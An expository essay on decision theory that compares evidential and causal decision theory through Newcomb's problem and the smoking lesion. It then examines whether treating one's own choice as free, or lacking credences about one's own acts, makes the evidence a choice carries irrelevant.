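# Treating one's own choice as free, and what that does to evidence in decision theory

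## Two rules for choosing and the cases where they disagree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. The usual advice is to put a value on each possible result, weight it by its probability, and take the option with the highest weighted average. That advice becomes unclear when a choice is evidence about a fact that is already settled, because the choice then changes how probable the fact looks without changing the fact itself.

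Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first wrote about Newcomb's problem, gave a plainer example in comments that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. The first died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and if he is the father, the son has the gene and will die of it too. The gene also makes people tend towards the scholarly life. The second man had neither the gene nor the tendency. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he dies young, but choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to pick baseball for that reason, since the son's choice doesn't affect who his father was.

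Few people would disagree with him about the son, but it is harder to say what entitles the son to ignore the sign. Perhaps he may treat his choice as free of the correlation between scholars and the gene. Several philosophers have held that anyone who deliberates must regard her own choice as free, and that this changes what evidence the choice gives her. They have meant different things by "free": that the choice is open, that her beliefs and desires do not settle it, that nothing causes it, or that it is independent of the past. Whether any of these would help the son depends on where evidence enters a decision.

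### Evidential and causal decision theory

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and decision theorists assume that an agent's credences obey the rules of probability. P(K) is her credence in K. Her conditional credence P(K|A) is her credence in K supposing that A is true, and it is standardly defined as P(K and A) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is above zero. Her options are the acts she is now choosing among. An outcome is what she gets if she takes a given option and the world is a given way, and its utility is a number for how much she values it.

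The "ways the world might be" need to be chosen with some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying affects it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a similar student who gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. On the chapter's utilities (1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing without it, −2 for failing without it), studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 and not studying has 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so she should study.

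To avoid that mistake, let a background state K be a full hypothesis about everything relevant that the agent's choice cannot influence. For example, K includes who the agent's father was but not whether the agent will pass an exam, though it may include how passing depends on studying. The utility of taking option A in background state K is u(A,K). If K leaves open some of the effects of A, then u(A,K) is an average over those effects.

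Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by

V(A) = Σ P(K|A) × u(A,K),

and causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A,K),

where both sums run over all the background states. The formulas differ in one term. EDT weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the background state given the option, and CDT weights it by her credence in the background state, full stop.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow distinguishes facts that an option would help to bring about from facts that it only indicates. When an agent supposes that she takes the option, she gets information about both. Information of the first sort is contained in u(A,K), which both rules use, so they agree about the student. Information of the second sort is contained in P(K|A), and CDT drops it by using P(K) instead. Other versions of CDT use credences in conditionals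 such as "if I were to do A, S would happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give equivalent advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

EDT is the simpler rule, since it needs no notion of cause beyond what is needed to describe the problem. The idea behind it is also natural. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), held that to prefer an act is to prefer the news that one will do it, because, as Gallow quotes him, "you make the news". For most decisions, the two rules recommend the same act.

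### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two rules recommend different choices. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, whichever option people take, and, for simplicity, that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

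There are two background states, one with the million in the box and one without. The payoffs are:

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Her credence that the million is there is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. EDT therefore yields

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

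V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Under EDT, she should take one box, by a wide margin. For CDT, let p be her credence that the million is there. Then U(one box) is $1,000,000 × p, and U(two boxes) is the same amount plus $1,000. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whether or not the million is there, so it is $1,000 better whatever the value of p.

Nozick went through the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers trying to resolve the puzzle. By his count, which Gardner printed, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist. Some of those who rejected the conditions thought that a choice is not genuine if someone can almost certainly predict it. These readers chose to write in, so the proportions show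 little about people in general, but the letters do show that both answers can seem obvious.

People who take one box nearly always leave rich, which is the argument for doing so, while the argument for taking both is that the money is already in the opaque box or it is not. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* strengthens the second argument by adding a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent therefore knows in advance what a fully informed adviser would tell her, yet EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

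The example of the friend also points to an odd feature of EDT, which is that it can favour avoiding information. Once the agent has seen the contents, her credence in the million is 1 or 0 whichever option she supposes she takes, so the correlation gives her no further evidence and both rules favour two boxes. Before she looks, however, an agent who follows EDT can foresee that looking would lead her to take both, and that a good predictor has probably left the opaque box empty for such people. The textbook chapter describes a case in which the predictor threatens to show the agent the contents unless she pays £100,000, and under EDT she should pay.

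Defenders of two-boxing still have to explain why their opponents end up richer. Their usual reply is that one-boxers were given better options and chose no better among them. As the chapter points out, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody concludes that a business-class ticket makes a person rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues instead that for almost any two theories one can construct cases where the first does better on average, and he describes a case with a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse. This greatly weakens the appeal to wealth as a general test of a theory, though it doesn't settle which box to take.

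The two rules can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Several of Nozick's correspondents worked out that, with these prizes, one box has the higher V when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The rules can also disagree in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two prisoners choose separately whether to confess. In the textbook's version, a prisoner gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But suppose one of them is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Her expected sentence is then 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent. EDT therefore favours silence, even though neither prisoner can influence the other, while CDT favours confession.

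### The smoking lesion

A medical case has the same pattern. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, and the two are correlated only because a lesion, present from early in life, causes both. (Many writers use a gene instead. Tobacco companies once promoted a similar story to explain away the statistics, and Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls his version "Big Tobacco's Dream".) An agent who would enjoy smoking but cares far more about avoiding cancer is deciding whether to smoke.

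Under CDT, she should smoke, because the pleasure of smoking makes her better off whether or not she has the lesion. Under EDT, if smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, she has a reason to abstain, and with enough at stake that reason outweighs the pleasure.

The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the prediction. Yet many people who would take one box would also smoke, and see no inconsistency. Part of the explanation is how the lesion works. If it leads people to smoke by making them want to, an agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Her conditional credence in the lesion is then the same whether she supposes that she smokes or that she abstains, so EDT also permits her to smoke. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*,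 makes the point by comparing this version with one in which a predictor-like being examines the smoker as an embryo. The argument about wanting to smoke has its own literature, and how widely it applies depends on what the agent knows about her own motives.

Newcomb's predictor leaves less room for such a reply. He correctly predicts what people finally do, so his prediction takes account of any change of mind along the way. Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* planned to settle on one box while the predictor was watching and then switch at the last moment. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. The presence of a lesion that produces a craving doesn't track a person's reasoning in this way. The smoking case also leaves more room for doubt because the correlation between smoking and the lesion holds among smokers at large, most of whom never thought about lesions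 when they chose to smoke. An agent who is working through the decision theory of smoking may doubt that she is typical of that group. The description of Newcomb's problem rules out this doubt.

None of this shows that the two cases deserve different answers once their details match. One can stipulate, as Stern does in stating the evidential verdict, that smoking remains evidence of the lesion given everything the agent knows. A follower of EDT should then abstain, just as she should take one box. Causal decision theorists think the medical case shows what is wrong with one-boxing. Nozick agreed with them about the boxes but cautioned that whatever makes one case hard and its parallel easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who argues from the parallel therefore has to explain the difference in difficulty without appealing to something that could be such a reason.

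### Accepting a correlation and giving it no weight

Causal decision theorists who take both boxes trust the prediction, so they expect to leave with only $1,000, but they still think taking both is the better choice. Nozick made this point to correct the many letter-writers who supposed that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor.

Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972, expresses the same attitude in one of the earliest statements of the theory. Stalnaker granted that an act can be evidence for a desirable state that it does nothing to produce. But "only an ostrich", he wrote, would count that as a reason to perform the act, since the agent would be trying to change the evidence while leaving the facts as they are. He added that an agent who has just taken both boxes would be rational to bet that the million is missing, and that if she had taken one box,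 she would have been rational to bet that it was there. She has no cause for regret, because choosing otherwise would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box. Joyce (2009), in a talk on the probabilities of acts, similarly says that under this theory the agent should ignore any part of an act's value that comes from its indicating something it does not cause.

A calculation of Gallow's shows where the correlation survives inside CDT. The theory uses the unconditional credence P(K), but an agent who trusts the predictor will let that credence depend on what she thinks she is going to do. Her credence, while deliberating, that she will take a given option is her act credence for that option. If b is her act credence for taking both boxes, her credence that the million is there is 0.01 × b + 0.99 × (1 − b). With the figures used above:

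| Act credence for two boxes | Credence in the million | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

As she grows more confident that she will take both boxes, she expects less money from either option, entirely because of the correlation. CDT compares the two options within a row, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. EDT assesses each option by the credences she would have if she learned that she was taking it, so it compares the one-box figure in the top row, $990,000, with the two-box figure in the bottom row, $11,000.

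An agent might instead treat her choice as uncorrelated with the prediction. Her credence that the million is there would then be the same, say 0.5, whether she supposed that she took one box or both. With those credences, EDT's formula gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, so she takes both boxes without using CDT. Stern describes a way to do the same in the smoking case. If the agent treats her option as an intervention, which sets whether she smokes from outside the causal model, it gives her no evidence about the gene. In general, the two rules cannot disagree once options are independent of background states, and the proof takes only a line.

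Both agents take both boxes, but they end up with different beliefs about what is inside. We can see the difference by offering each of them, just after she chooses, a ticket that pays $100 if the million is there. Stalnaker's agent, whose credence has fallen to 0.01, should pay at most $1. The agent who regards her choice as uncorrelated with the prediction should pay up to $50, unless she brings the correlation back as soon as she has chosen. In that case she has to explain why it was absent while she was deciding, since she began by believing that the predictor is right 99 times in 100.

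## Five ways of treating a choice as free, and which one makes evidence irrelevant

An agent who regards her choice as uncorrelated with the prediction takes both boxes even if she follows EDT. Calling the choice free doesn't by itself justify that attitude, because people who call a choice free usually mean something other than "uncorrelated". The word "free" can express at least five assumptions about a choice, and only one of them is about correlation.

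| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Openness | The agent's act credence for every option lies strictly between 0 and 1. |
| No act credences | While she deliberates, the agent has no credence, high or low, that she will take any given option. |
| Indeterminacy | Earlier facts, including the agent's beliefs and desires, do not settle which option she takes. |
| Causal exogeneity | Nothing in the agent's causal model causes her choice. |
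| Evidential independence | Supposing that she takes an option never changes the agent's credence in any background state. |

Evidential independence means that P(K|A) = P(K) for every option A and every background state K. Like openness, it describes the agent's credences. Indeterminacy describes the world, so an agent can be wrong about it, and she treats a choice as undetermined by believing or assuming that it is. A causal model describes which things affect which, so whether a choice is causally exogenous depends on what the agent includes in her model. Nobody can make all five assumptions at once, because an agent who has no act credences has none between 0 and 1.

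### Evidential independence makes the two rules agree

If evidential independence holds, we can replace each P(K|A) in EDT's formula with P(K). For any option A,

V(A) = Σ P(K|A) × u(A,K) = Σ P(K) × u(A,K) = U(A).

Each option therefore has the same value under both rules, so both rules rank the options the same way. The proof doesn't mention causes or how the choice comes about.

No weaker condition on the agent's credences guarantees this result for all payoffs. Suppose that P(K|A) is 0.8 and P(K) is 0.5. Option A pays 1 if K is true and 0 otherwise, and the agent's only other option pays 0.6 for certain. The expected value of A is 0.8 under EDT and 0.5 under CDT, so EDT recommends A and CDT recommends the certain 0.6. The same happens whenever P(K|A) and P(K) differ, however slightly, and the certain payoff falls between them.

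In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box, and let p be the same whether she supposes that she takes one box or both. EDT's calculation is then the same as CDT's, and the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever p is.

To have these credences, however, the agent must think that the predictor can't tell which option she will take. If she takes one box, he is right only if the million is there, to which she gives credence p. If she takes both, he is right only if the million is missing, to which she gives credence 1 − p. The two figures add up to 1, whereas for the predictor in the original story they add up to 1.98. A predictor could still have an excellent record under independence. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes and that he predicts two boxes every time without looking at anyone. He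 is right 99% of the time, but his prediction has nothing to do with what each person chooses. Newcomb's story excludes such a record, because its predictor is just as reliable about people who take one box.

The independence must also be nearly perfect. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r whichever option the agent takes. Then

V(one box) = r × $1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

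Taking one box has the higher value when 2r − 1 > 0.001, or r > 0.5005. Nozick's correspondents found this same threshold. A predictor who tosses a coin has an r of 0.5. If r is just one percentage point higher, at 0.51, one box is worth $510,000 and two boxes are worth $491,000.

The threshold depends on the prizes. EDT favours one box whenever P(million|one box) exceeds P(million|two boxes) by more than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 here. If the opaque box might hold a billion dollars, a difference of just over one in a million would be enough. So a follower of EDT who wants to take both boxes can't just argue that free choices are only loosely connected with the past. She needs the correlation to disappear, or at least to be too weak to matter at the stakes she faces.

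### Choices that nothing settles in advance

Many philosophers who discuss freedom in deliberation have indeterminacy in mind. In *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, Searle (2010) describes the experience that makes it attractive to assume our choices are undetermined. A person deciding how to vote has reasons on each side, but she doesn't normally feel that they force her decision. Searle calls this a gap between the reasons and the decision. He finds similar gaps between deciding to do something and starting to do it, and between starting a long project, such as learning French, and carrying it through. We experience no such gap in digestion, or in seeing a nearby object in daylight.

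Searle also argues that nobody can make a choice without presupposing that they are free in this sense. A customer choosing between pork and veal can't escape the presupposition by telling the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait to see what he decides, because he could only understand his refusal to choose as a free act. Searle thinks we can't give up the presupposition when we act, but that this doesn't show that it is true.

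Some philosophers doubt that people always presuppose even this much. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001) gives the example of a man who carries an umbrella because it is about to rain. He may well regard the coming rain as both a sufficient reason and a sufficient cause for carrying it. The review also argues that when someone has successfully acted on an intention, her motives and intention together can have been a sufficient cause on that occasion, even if people with similar motives sometimes fail to act.

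An older argument, from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), starts from the nature of reason. Kant held that if a person thought something outside her reason was directing her judgement, she would have to attribute the judgement to an impulse rather than to her reason. Reason must therefore regard itself as the source of its own principles, and a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". Kant added that his moral theory didn't need a proof that such beings really are free, because the laws that would bind a free being also bind one that can't act without thinking of itself as free.

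Suppose, though, that the choice really is undetermined. It can still be evidence about the past. Let people with the smoking lesion have a 0.8 chance of smoking and people without it a 0.2 chance, where these are each person's chances given everything that has happened before the choice. Nothing settles whether a particular person will smoke. Suppose also that the lesion produces no craving or other sign that the agent could notice, and that half of all people have it. Among 1,000 people, we would expect to find:

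| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 400 | 100 |
| No lesion | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 smokers, 400 have the lesion. The agent's credence that she has it should therefore be 0.8 if she supposes that she smokes and 0.2 if she supposes that she abstains. Her unconditional credence is 0.5. If smoking is worth 1 to her and the lesion costs her 100 through the cancer it causes, the two rules give these values:

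| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 − 0.8 × 100 = −79 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |
| CDT | 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49 | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. The lesion leaves room for Searle's gap, because it isn't sufficient for smoking. But a cause can be correlated with its effect without being sufficient for it.

To get from indeterminacy to independence, we would have to add that the chance of smoking is the same with the lesion as without it. Bayes' theorem shows why:

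P(K|A) = P(K) × P(A|K) / P(A).

An option is evidence for a background state when it is more probable in that state than it is overall. If the chance of smoking were 0.8 for everyone, P(A|K) would equal P(A), and smoking would not be evidence of the lesion. But then the lesion would make no difference to whether people smoke, and an agent who learns only that her choice is undetermined has no reason to believe this.

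### What a deliberator has to presume

Even the claim that deliberators must believe in indeterminacy is doubtful. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, argues against what he calls the Standard Interpretation, which he attributes to Richard Taylor, Peter van Inwagen and others. On this view, a person who deliberates assumes that nothing up to now has determined her choice, so a determinist who deliberates would contradict herself.

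Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path while a companion questions him. The hiker says he can take either path, depending on which he chooses. He can't yet tell which he will take, and he isn't aware of anything that will cause him to choose one or the other. Kapitan thinks these answers reveal two presumptions. The first, efficacy, is that the hiker would take a given path if and only if he chose to. The second, contingency, is that none of his beliefs, alone or together, imply that he will take that path or that he won't.

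Efficacy isn't enough to make an agent regard an option as open. In another of Kapitan's examples, Nadia walks into an ice cream shop knowing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste and expects it to give her a rash, and she believes that this will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't regard chocolate as open to her. Kapitan can explain this because his condition requires her beliefs to leave an option open, and they imply that she won't have chocolate. His condition concerns only her beliefs, while the Standard Interpretation requires her to presume that the entire past leaves the option open.

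He suspects that part of the appeal of the Standard Interpretation comes from an ambiguity. Saying that a deliberating person "doesn't believe her choice is determined" can mean either that she lacks the belief or that she thinks it false. She has a belief that conflicts with determinism only in the second case. A determinist believes that whatever she is going to do is already determined, but she needn't believe of any particular option that it is the determined one.

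Kapitan tests the two views by using the ice cream shop again. Nadia has ruled out chocolate, which leaves 32 flavours. An astrologer has convinced her that it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one of these, but she doesn't know which. Under the Standard Interpretation, she can't deliberate about what to order, because she doesn't regard every flavour as undetermined. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. Nadia is hungry, has preferences, and knows that she will get a flavour only by choosing it, so she has every reason to think about which would be best. He concedes that others may have different intuitions and that experimental psychology might have to settle the matter.

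In *Can Determinists Act Under the Idea of Freedom?*, Fricke (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's text. On his reading, Kant's argument shows only that a rational agent can't act while aware that she is following an invalid principle, and believing in determinism doesn't give her that awareness. Fricke also answers the objection that determinists can only predict their actions and can't deliberate about them. He replies that a good way to predict what someone will do is to ask what she has decided, so prediction often depends on deliberation and can't replace it.

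Fricke also discusses the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard's view that we must choose "as if" we were free, whatever we believe about determinism. Fricke notes that one way to make this consistent is to treat freedom as an assumption we adopt in order to choose. In decision theory, however, such an assumption affects the evidence only if it changes P(K|A), and the lesion example shows that an agent can assume indeterminacy without changing P(K|A).

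The dispute about determinists continues. Van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. The man apparently can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Kapitan's explanation is that he doesn't presume efficacy, meaning that he would leave by a given door if he chose to. But *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) argues that Derk Pereboom's later, similar account fails to explain why deliberation is rational in some cases and irrational in others.

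If Kapitan is right, deliberation requires something close to openness. Suppose an agent correctly presumes that her beliefs leave each option open, and suppose full belief is a credence of 1. Then she has no act credence of 0 or 1, so either her act credences lie strictly between 0 and 1, as openness requires, or she has none.

### Freedom from evidence about one's own choice

In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016), the philosopher Alison Fernandes compares several explanations of why deliberators seem free that don't claim their choices are undetermined. She sorts them by how they treat an agent's evidence of her own decision. According to ignorance accounts, which she bases on conditions proposed by Kapitan and Isaac Levi, the agent seems free partly because she doesn't know what she will decide. According to unconstraint accounts, she seems free because evidence of her decision doesn't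 restrict what she may believe about it.

David Velleman's unconstraint account identifies a decision with a belief about what one is going to do. Fernandes explains it with the example of Tamsin, who is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. Tamsin wants to know what she is doing as she does it, so she is inclined to act as she expects to. If she comes to believe that she will go to bed, she will, and the same is true of staying up. She can't be wrong in either case, so Velleman concludes that she is entitled to form either belief. Joyce and Jenann Ismael identify a decision with a belief about the decision itself. This belief makes itself true, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

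Now suppose someone reliable tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she fully believes it. On an unconstraint account, she can still sensibly deliberate about whether to go. On an ignorance account she can't, because staying up is no longer a serious possibility for her. Ignorance accounts therefore require openness, while unconstraint accounts do not.

Fernandes thinks that ignorance accounts are more promising. Her first objection to unconstraint accounts is that a person isn't entitled to form a belief just because forming it would give them evidence for it. In one example, a boy called Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he expects for Christmas, because his mother finds out what it is and buys it. This doesn't justify him in believing now that he will get a toy bear. Fernandes also argues that unconstraint accounts take for granted an ability to form beliefs at will. She imagines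 a man called Raamy who is so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to. But he is too frightened to form the belief, and he doesn't feel free to swim.

These objections count against Velleman's explanation of why people feel free. But even if he were right, it wouldn't follow that an agent's choice is evidentially independent. Both kinds of account concern P(A), what an agent may believe about her own choice, whereas independence depends on P(K|A). Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem may set her credence that she will take both boxes anywhere between 0 and 1. Wherever she sets it, her credence in the million is still 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both, so EDT still recommends taking one box.

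According to Fernandes, Huw Price combines the two kinds of account when he explains why agents shouldn't treat their decisions as evidence about the past. She replies that the strength of an agent's evidence doesn't change just because the agent would be justified in going against it. If Tamsin has heard from a reliable source that she will go to bed, she has strong evidence that she will, even if she is free to stay up.

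### What else would give independence

Openness does not guarantee independence, for the same reason. An agent with an act credence of 0.5 for each option satisfies openness, but she can still have a credence of 0.99 that the million is there given that she takes one box, and 0.01 given that she takes two.

Independence implies openness on the standard definition of conditional credence, because P(K|A) has a value only if P(A) is above zero. If the agent has at least two options and can take only one, no option can have a credence of 1 either.

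Independence doesn't require indeterminacy, however. Suppose the hiker's past has already settled that he will go left, and heavy rain has flooded one of the paths. If the causes of his choice have no connection with the rain, his choice gives him no evidence about which path is flooded. He can therefore believe in determinism and still have evidentially independent credences. He might even know that he goes left out of habit and include the habit in his causal model. His choice would then have a cause in the model but still be independent of the flood.

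Causal exogeneity doesn't imply independence without a further premise. An agent might draw a model of Newcomb's problem that contains only her choice, the contents of the opaque box and her winnings, with nothing causing the choice. She could still know the predictor's record and expect the contents to match what she does. To conclude that her choice and the contents are independent, she needs the principle that a variable with no causes in a model is independent of everything in the model that it doesn't affect. That principle is plausible only if the model hasn't left out a common cause of her choice and the contents.

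Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that no rational deliberator has act credences. This is the crowding-out thesis, named after Levi's slogan that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. If we define conditional credence as a ratio, P(K|A) is undefined for an agent without act credences, so she neither satisfies nor violates evidential independence, and EDT can't rank her options. CDT still ranks taking both boxes above taking one, as long as she has some credence that the million is there.

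She could instead treat conditional credences as basic, so that they don't depend on act credences. Based on the predictor's record, she might then have a credence of 0.99 that the million is there supposing she takes one box, and 0.01 supposing she takes both, even though she has no credence about which she will do. With those figures, EDT again recommends taking one box.

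## Whether someone deliberating can have probabilities for her own options

According to the crowding-out thesis, an agent who is still deciding what to do in Newcomb's problem can't think there is a 70% chance that she will take both boxes, at least not rationally. If conditional credences are defined as ratios of unconditional ones, she then lacks the credences conditional on her options that EDT needs. The thesis also makes trouble for CDT, because it is hard to see how she could judge how likely the million is to be there without some view about which choice the predictor foresaw.

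In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" can express. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a credence of 0 or 1, which still allows her a credence of 70%. The strong thesis is that she gives them no credence at all. Many philosophers, including Jeffrey, have held some version of the weak thesis, but few have held the strong one, which is the crowding-out thesis proper.

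In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adjusts both claims. Having a credence of 0 in something isn't the same as ruling it out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads doesn't settle at one half is 0, but it's still possible. So Levi's own weak thesis is that the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility. His strong thesis excludes imprecise credences as well as exact ones, so an agent who put her chance of taking both boxes "somewhere between 60% and 80%" would also violate it. Both theses allow her to predict what other people will do, and what she will do in choices she isn't making now.

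### Betting on one's own choice

The best-known arguments for the strong thesis start from the idea that a person's bets reveal her credences. If someone would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket for $90 that pays $200 if it rains, then her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and we can take this to be her credence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey built his theory of probability on this idea in 1926. He took the degree of a belief to be the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, and he regarded ordinary life as a series of bets, in which a person who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

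Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show what happens when we apply Ramsey's method to an agent's present options. Call one of her options gamble A, which pays one amount if some proposition is true and another amount if it is false. To measure her credence that she will accept A, we would have to offer her a second gamble, B, which pays one amount if she accepts A and another if she doesn't. Suppose that A has an expected value of $2 to her, and that B gives her $5 if she accepts A and costs her $3 if she refuses it. She then has four possibilities:

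| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A | $2 + $5 = $7 | $2 |
| Refuse A | −$3 | $0 |

She should accept both. If B were a bet on somebody else's choice, its value would depend on how likely that person was to accept A. At a credence of 0.1 it would be worth 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $3 = −$2.20, and at 0.9 it would be worth $4.20. But she can win B just by accepting A, so her decision doesn't depend on such a calculation. Taking B adds $5 to the value of accepting A and subtracts $3 from the value of refusing it. Her response shows which total she prefers, not how likely she thought she was to accept A.

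Spohn gave an earlier argument of this kind in 1977, and Rabinowicz reconstructs it with an example. An agent prefers option B to option A by 4 units. Someone offers her a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. The net gain of 5 outweighs her preference for B, so she takes the bet and does A. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, and she declines. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases, so her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the ratio. She therefore has no betting rate for A, and if a credence is a betting rate, she has no credence in A either.

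As it stands, the argument requires her to be certain that she would do A if she bet on it. Believing that A is under her control isn't enough, because betting on an act is different from deciding to do it. Being sure that she is rational could give her that certainty. But if she is sure of this and can work out which option is best, she is also sure what she will do, which conflicts with the weak thesis. Spohn presumably didn't mean to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

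Rabinowicz therefore considers a weaker version, which assumes only that the agent thinks she would probably do A if she bet on it. Being offered the bet then raises her credence that she will do A, so trying to measure the credence changes it. This version seems to prove too much, since an offer to bet on whether she goes running next week could also change how likely she is to run, and most people think they can have credences about what they will do next week. One could avoid the problem by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that it gives her no new motive. This works for next week's run, but not for a choice she makes at the same moment as the bet, because she has no time to forget.

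Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. A credence measures how strongly someone believes something, and betting is only one of the ways it can guide her. Joyce made a similar reply to Levi in 2002, arguing that credences about one's own acts are not incoherent just because they are hard to measure with bets.

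Rabinowicz also looks for an arrangement that would reveal act credences without changing them. Suppose the agent can commit to trading a ticket that pays $100 if she does A, at a price of $60. She doesn't know whether she will have to buy or sell the ticket, or how likely either is. If P(A) is her credence that she will do A, buying is worth $100 × P(A) − $60 to her, and selling is worth $60 − $100 × P(A). One of these is negative unless P(A) is exactly 0.6. If she judges the commitment by the worse of its two expected values, she will accept it only at a price that matches her act credence. Since she doesn't know which side of the bet she will be on, the commitment gives her no extra reason to do A or to avoid it.

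The arrangement is artificial, as Rabinowicz admits, and it relies on a cautious rule for choosing under complete uncertainty. Under Levi's own rule, she would turn the commitment down. Still, the arrangement shows that act credences could conceivably be linked to some kind of betting. The betting argument establishes a narrower claim than the strong thesis, namely that a deliberating agent has no credence in her present options if we define credence by ordinary bets, as Ramsey did. Liu and Price agree that the result depends on the definition.

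### Levi's argument that rationality would have nothing to forbid

Levi's argument also uses bets, but its conclusion is about the purpose of principles of rational choice. Suppose an agent has two options, a and b, and prefers a.

1. If she has a credence that she will choose a, it equals her fair betting rate for a.
2. She can combine a bet on a with choosing a, and so make sure of winning. She should therefore pay any price up to the full prize, which means that her betting rate for a is 1.
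3. So she is certain that she will choose a.
4. Something is an option for her only if she regards it as a serious possibility that she will choose it.
5. So b is not an option. The same reasoning excludes every inferior act, and principles of rational choice never rule out anything that is available.

Levi finds the last result unacceptable, because such principles are supposed to help an agent choose among things she could do. He keeps the weak thesis, which is the fourth step, and concludes that she shouldn't have credences for her options.

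Rabinowicz objects to the second step because an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry would be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he would change lanes, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, an agent might be happy to choose a and bet on it, but unwilling to pay the full prize for the bet alone, in case she doesn't choose a.

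Levi replies that this misdescribes her situation. While she deliberates, the offer of a bet doubles her options, and "choose a and take the bet" is one of them. Something is an option for her only if she is sure that she would carry it out if she chose it, so she cannot have the driver's doubt. If she considers the bet separately, as something whose result she doesn't settle, she is predicting and not deliberating.

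This seems right about what she would pay, but it leaves the first step open to objection, because the price reflects her power to make sure she wins the bet and is little evidence of her expectations. Levi says that a betting rate for a present option wouldn't reveal a degree of belief. He and Rabinowicz therefore agree that the number from such a bet is not a credence, but disagree about whether she could have a credence that can be revealed in some other way.

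Levi's position in 2007 is also milder than the slogan suggests. He allows that an agent could coherently assign act credences while deliberating, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" because she couldn't use them to calculate the expected value of anything. This objection is weaker if she has another use for them.

### What act credences might be for

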